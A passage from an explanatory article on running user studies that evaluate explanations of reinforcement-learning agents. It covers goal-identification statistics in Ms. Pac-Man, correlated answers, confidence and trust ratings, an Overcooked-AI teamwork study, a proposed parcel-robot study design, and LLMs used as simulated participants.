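| Agent's true goal | Right answers with reward summaries | Times people chose "lose a life" |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 31 of 100 | 3 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 31 of 97 | 15 |
| Survive | 27 of 102 | 6 |
| Lose a life | 51 of 101 | 51 |

Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative expected rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign. For the other three goals combined, people gave 89 right answers out of 299. Guessing would give about 75, and any total from 61 to 89 would be unsurprising.

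Even this small excess doesn't show that people could tell the other three goals apart. Positive rewards are enough to rule out "lose a life", which people chose only 24 times for these agents. In the remaining 275 answers, they chose among three goals and were right 32% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. So the whole result for reward summaries could come from people noticing whether the rewards were positive or negative.

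Accuracy on a single goal can also be misleading when people favour one answer. With the next-action sentences, people identified the surviving agent 46% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers, whatever the agent's goal was. They could therefore have reached most of that 46% without understanding the agent.

### Four answers from one person

The calculation above treats the 400 answers as independent. That is correct if everybody guesses at random, but not if some people understand an explanation and others don't. Someone who misreads the chart once will probably misread it the same way on the next three questions, so we learn less from her four answers than from one answer from each of four people.

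The video results show this. From the published counts, we can work out how many people got each number of questions right, and compare this with what we would expect if every answer had the same independent 53% chance:

| Right answers out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 9 | 24 | 23 | 33 | 11 |
| Expected if independent | 5 | 22 | 37 | 28 | 8 |

More people than expected did very well or very badly, and fewer were in the middle. If each person gives $m$ answers and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total grows by a factor of

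$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The spread in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, so the factor is $1 + 3 \times 0.12 = 1.36$. The 400 answers are then equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 53% grows from 4.9 to 5.7 percentage points.

In the worst case, with a correlation of 1, the 400 answers would give only as much information as 100 independent ones. Totals between 66 and 134 would then be unsurprising if average accuracy were 25%. The reward summaries' total of 140 would still be above this range, so the finding that they beat chance doesn't depend on the answers being independent, though findings about smaller differences between explanations might. Answers to the same question are also linked, because five people saw each combination of screen, agent and explanation, and an unusually clear video would have helped all five.

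The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per person and compare people. More elaborate statistical models can also allow for differences between questions.

### Confidence, satisfaction and trust

Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study were "confident" or "very confident" in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those 859 were right. Confidence predicted accuracy best with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next-action sentences, only 10 of the 48 "very confident" answers were right. Participants' average confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.159).

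Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between people's accuracy and how well they felt they understood when they rated the explanations overall. The next-action sentences got almost the same rating for understanding as the videos, although people were right only slightly more than half as often with them. The reward summaries got the lowest ratings but led to the second-highest accuracy.

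"Confident" on a five-point scale doesn't correspond to a percentage, so the study can't show exactly how overconfident people were. Asking "how likely is it that you are right?" would fix this, because researchers could compare an average answer of 80% directly with an accuracy of 38%.

Many studies still rely on ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026) assesses explainability by asking participants how much they agree with statements about the explanations. On average, participants gave 4.63 for how well they felt they understood what the agents were doing and 4.00 for how well they felt they could anticipate the agents' next moves. These ratings do not measure how often participants could anticipate a move correctly.

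Trust is even harder to interpret. Suppose one parcel robot succeeds on 95% of its trips and another on 60%. A good explanation should raise people's trust in the better robot and lower it in the worse one, so average trust might not change. If a study reports only that an explanation increased trust, the explanation may have helped people judge the robots or led them to rely on one that often fails.

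Ratings and performance do sometimes improve together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more prediction questions correctly with the new explanations than with a baseline, and rated the new explanations higher. Ratings also provide information that accuracy can't, because people may refuse to use a tiresome explanation that would help them, like the programs in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend collecting both measures and checking whether they agree.

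### Working with an agent that explains itself

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested explanations during teamwork. Their 38 participants played Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup in a cramped kitchen. The other cook was a trained agent with two levels. The higher-level policy, called the manager, chose among 12 subtasks such as "place onion in pot", and the lower-level policy carried out the movements.

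The explanations stated which subtask the manager had chosen, for instance with "Now I'll" followed by the subtask. In a pilot, people found constant messages overwhelming, so the software sent messages only at certain moments, such as when the human was in the agent's way, and at most once every six seconds. Fourteen people read the messages, ten heard them and fourteen got none. Everyone played four 80-second games.

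The explanations brought no significant benefit. People without them scored 125 on average, and people with them scored 114 (p = 0.136). Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the explanations' effect runs from about 25 points worse to 4 points better. Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that their study could reliably detect only large effects, so it may have missed a smaller one. People with explanations improved faster from game to game, by 9.3 points compared with 4.6 for people without them, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.087).

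Most of the participants were also experienced gamers, who may have worked out a good strategy without help. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues in which short status messages helped novices, while explanations made experts perform worse.

A more specific problem with the messages was that the manager chose again at every time step, so the agent could announce one subtask and switch to another a moment later. One participant noticed that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". The messages were accurate when the software sent them, but people took them as promises. Participants wanted to know what the agent would do over the next several seconds, and a policy without a plan can't provide that information.

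People who heard the messages rated their bond with the agent at 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for people who read them and 4.65 for people who received no messages. The researchers suggest that speech made the agent seem like a partner, which made its changes of mind more disappointing. This result needs replication because it comes from only ten listeners, and the shorter version of the paper that Fernandes and Sardinha published at the AAMAS 2026 conference reports no significant effect on any of these ratings with the same number of participants.

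### A study for the parcel robot

Suppose we want to know whether an explanation helps people understand how the parcel robot treats mud. A sound study could work like this:

1. **Two groups.** Everyone watches the same clips of the robot in its first task. One group also reads that it takes a detour if this adds fewer than three steps for each mud tile avoided. The other group spends the same time watching the clips again.
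2. **New floor plans.** The explanation disappears, and people predict the robot's route on plans they haven't seen.
3. **A known answer.** The researchers run the actual policy on every plan and use its routes as the right answers. They don't assume that it follows the rule.
4. **Confidence.** After each prediction, people say how likely they are to be right, from 50% to 100%.
5. **A new task.** Everyone watches clips of the robot after the penalty for mud has dropped. The explanation group also reads that it fell from 3 to 1. Both groups then predict routes on more new plans.
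6. **A delay.** A week later, people answer questions about both tasks on another set of plans, without seeing the explanation again.

The group without an explanation is essential because 50% may not be the right baseline. People may predict some decisions well without any explanation, as in the reward-bar study by Anderson and colleagues. Removing the explanation before the test also matters. Participants in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study had the decision tree in front of them, so their scores showed that they could use it but not that they would remember it.

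The floor plans should separate the right belief from likely wrong ones. In the table, a cross marks a wrong prediction:

| Extra steps on the dry route | Mud tiles avoided | Robot's route | Belief: "it avoids all mud" | Belief: "it accepts at most two extra steps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | dry | dry | dry |
| 4 | 1 | muddy | dry ✗ | muddy |
| 4 | 2 | dry | dry | muddy ✗ |
| 8 | 2 | muddy | dry ✗ | muddy |
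| 8 | 3 | dry | dry | muddy ✗ |
| 10 | 3 | muddy | dry ✗ | muddy |

Each route is correct on half of the plans, so always choosing the same route scores 50%. The errors also show what someone believes. If the test included only the first two plans, a person who thinks the robot never accepts more than two extra steps would get a perfect score.

For the new task, the researchers need some plans where the robot's route changes and others where it doesn't. If the dry route takes four extra steps and the muddy route crosses two mud tiles, the robot switches from the dry route to the muddy one. Someone who hasn't noticed the change will get this plan wrong. If the dry route takes two extra steps and the muddy route crosses three mud tiles, the robot stays on the dry route, and someone who thinks it no longer avoids mud will get the plan wrong. Only a person who gets both kinds of plan right has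 understood how far the adaptation goes.

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is

$$n \approx 16 \times \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of people's scores}}{\text{smallest difference}}\right)^2$$

people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a difference of 10 points matters, the study needs $16 \times 2^2 = 64$ people per group. It needs more at the start, because some people won't return after a week, just as some of Narayan's participants missed the second test.

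### Was the explanation wrong, or did people misread it?

When people predict a robot's route badly, the explanation may be unfaithful, or they may have misunderstood a faithful one. To find out which, researchers can apply the explanation literally to every test question, ideally with software, and compare the robot's route, the route that follows from the explanation, and the person's answer.

Suppose the explanation gives the penalty for mud as 5, but the robot acts on a penalty of 3. On a plan with one mud tile and a four-step detour, the explanation implies the dry route, but the robot drives through the mud. A person who answers "dry" has understood the explanation, and their answer is wrong because the explanation gives the wrong penalty. With a two-step detour, both penalties lead to the dry route, so a person who answers "muddy" has misread the explanation or ignored it.

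| | Answer follows from the explanation | Answer doesn't follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation matches the robot** | Right, probably through understanding | Wrong, through misunderstanding |
| **Explanation doesn't match the robot** | Wrong, because the explanation misled her | Right, through luck or other knowledge |

One answer is weak evidence, but answers to 20 questions can show a clear pattern. The table shows only whether the explanation predicts the robot's routes on these plans, so the researchers should also include changes, such as a new penalty, that would reveal whether the explanation gives a false reason.

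Studies can also control how accurate the explanations are. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares different kinds of explanation that all match the AI's output in 90% of cases, so differences in people's predictions are unlikely to come from one kind being more accurate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, instead varied the accuracy of a single kind. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether a certain short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted that stretch, but for some groups the researchers moved the highlight partly off it.

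| Overlap between heatmap and true stretch | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | People who named the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Less accurate explanations clearly did harm, although the difference between 100% and 85% accuracy was inconclusive. Even with a perfect heatmap, 28 of 51 people got fewer than 80% of the answers right, and many of them were close to chance. Their difficulty was in using the explanation. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all groups described only the highlighting, not the line underneath.

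Good predictions didn't guarantee a correct mental model either. Of the 23 people with perfect heatmaps who scored at least 80%, only 12 named the correct rule, while nine named a wrong one and two named none, though some of these 11 may have known the rule and struggled to put it into words. It would make sense to ask the parcel robot's users to state its rule as well as predict its routes.

Ratings were least useful when explanations were poor. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than coin flips. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmap was perfect, but otherwise there was mostly almost no correlation. This was a classification task with a simulated AI, so the accuracy at which explanations stop helping may be quite different for a policy.

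### What simulated users can replace

Language models can answer survey questions much faster and more cheaply than people. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven models to repeat one user study of explanations and reproduced most of its conclusions. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried 14 models on adaptations of five human studies, including one in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve an AI's training data.

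The researchers checked whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people did, because they didn't expect the scores themselves to match. Suppose people get 64% right with one explanation and 59% with another. A model that gets 90% and 86% scores much higher than people on both but still ranks them correctly. If it gets 90% and 92%, the ranking is wrong. The order stays the same when the model's errors on the two explanations differ by less than the gap between the human scores, so it is hardest to reproduce when that gap is small.

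The average agreement with the human rankings was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is an identical ranking and −1 is the reverse. This is encouraging, but three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of all possible orderings of three conditions give a positive score. Two Claude models matched the human ranking perfectly in a study about teaching but scored −0.5 in the one about improving training data. None of the five studies was about a policy that acts over many steps.

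Collecting more simulated answers doesn't solve this problem. With 100 runs per model, the models' own rankings were fairly stable, but a stable ranking can still differ from the human one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with people from four countries on tasks done with an AI agent, and calls the simulated users unreliable proxies. Researchers can at least check a simulation against known results before relying on it. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) presents a platform that turns published human studies into such checks.

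For the parcel robot, simulated users could try out the questions before any person sees them. This might reveal an ambiguous floor plan, a question that anyone can answer without the explanation, or an explanation too poor to be worth testing on people. Kenny and colleagues likewise recommend simulated users as a supplement to user studies, for instance to choose which explanations to pilot.

Tests that use language models in place of people can't show how many people will understand an explanation, how confident people will be when they are wrong, or what they will remember a week later. These tests may also miss problems that come from human attention. In the kitchen study, one participant noticed the agent's written messages only in the last game because they had been watching the middle of the screen. A language model wouldn't overlook the messages in this way, because it receives them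 as part of its prompt.
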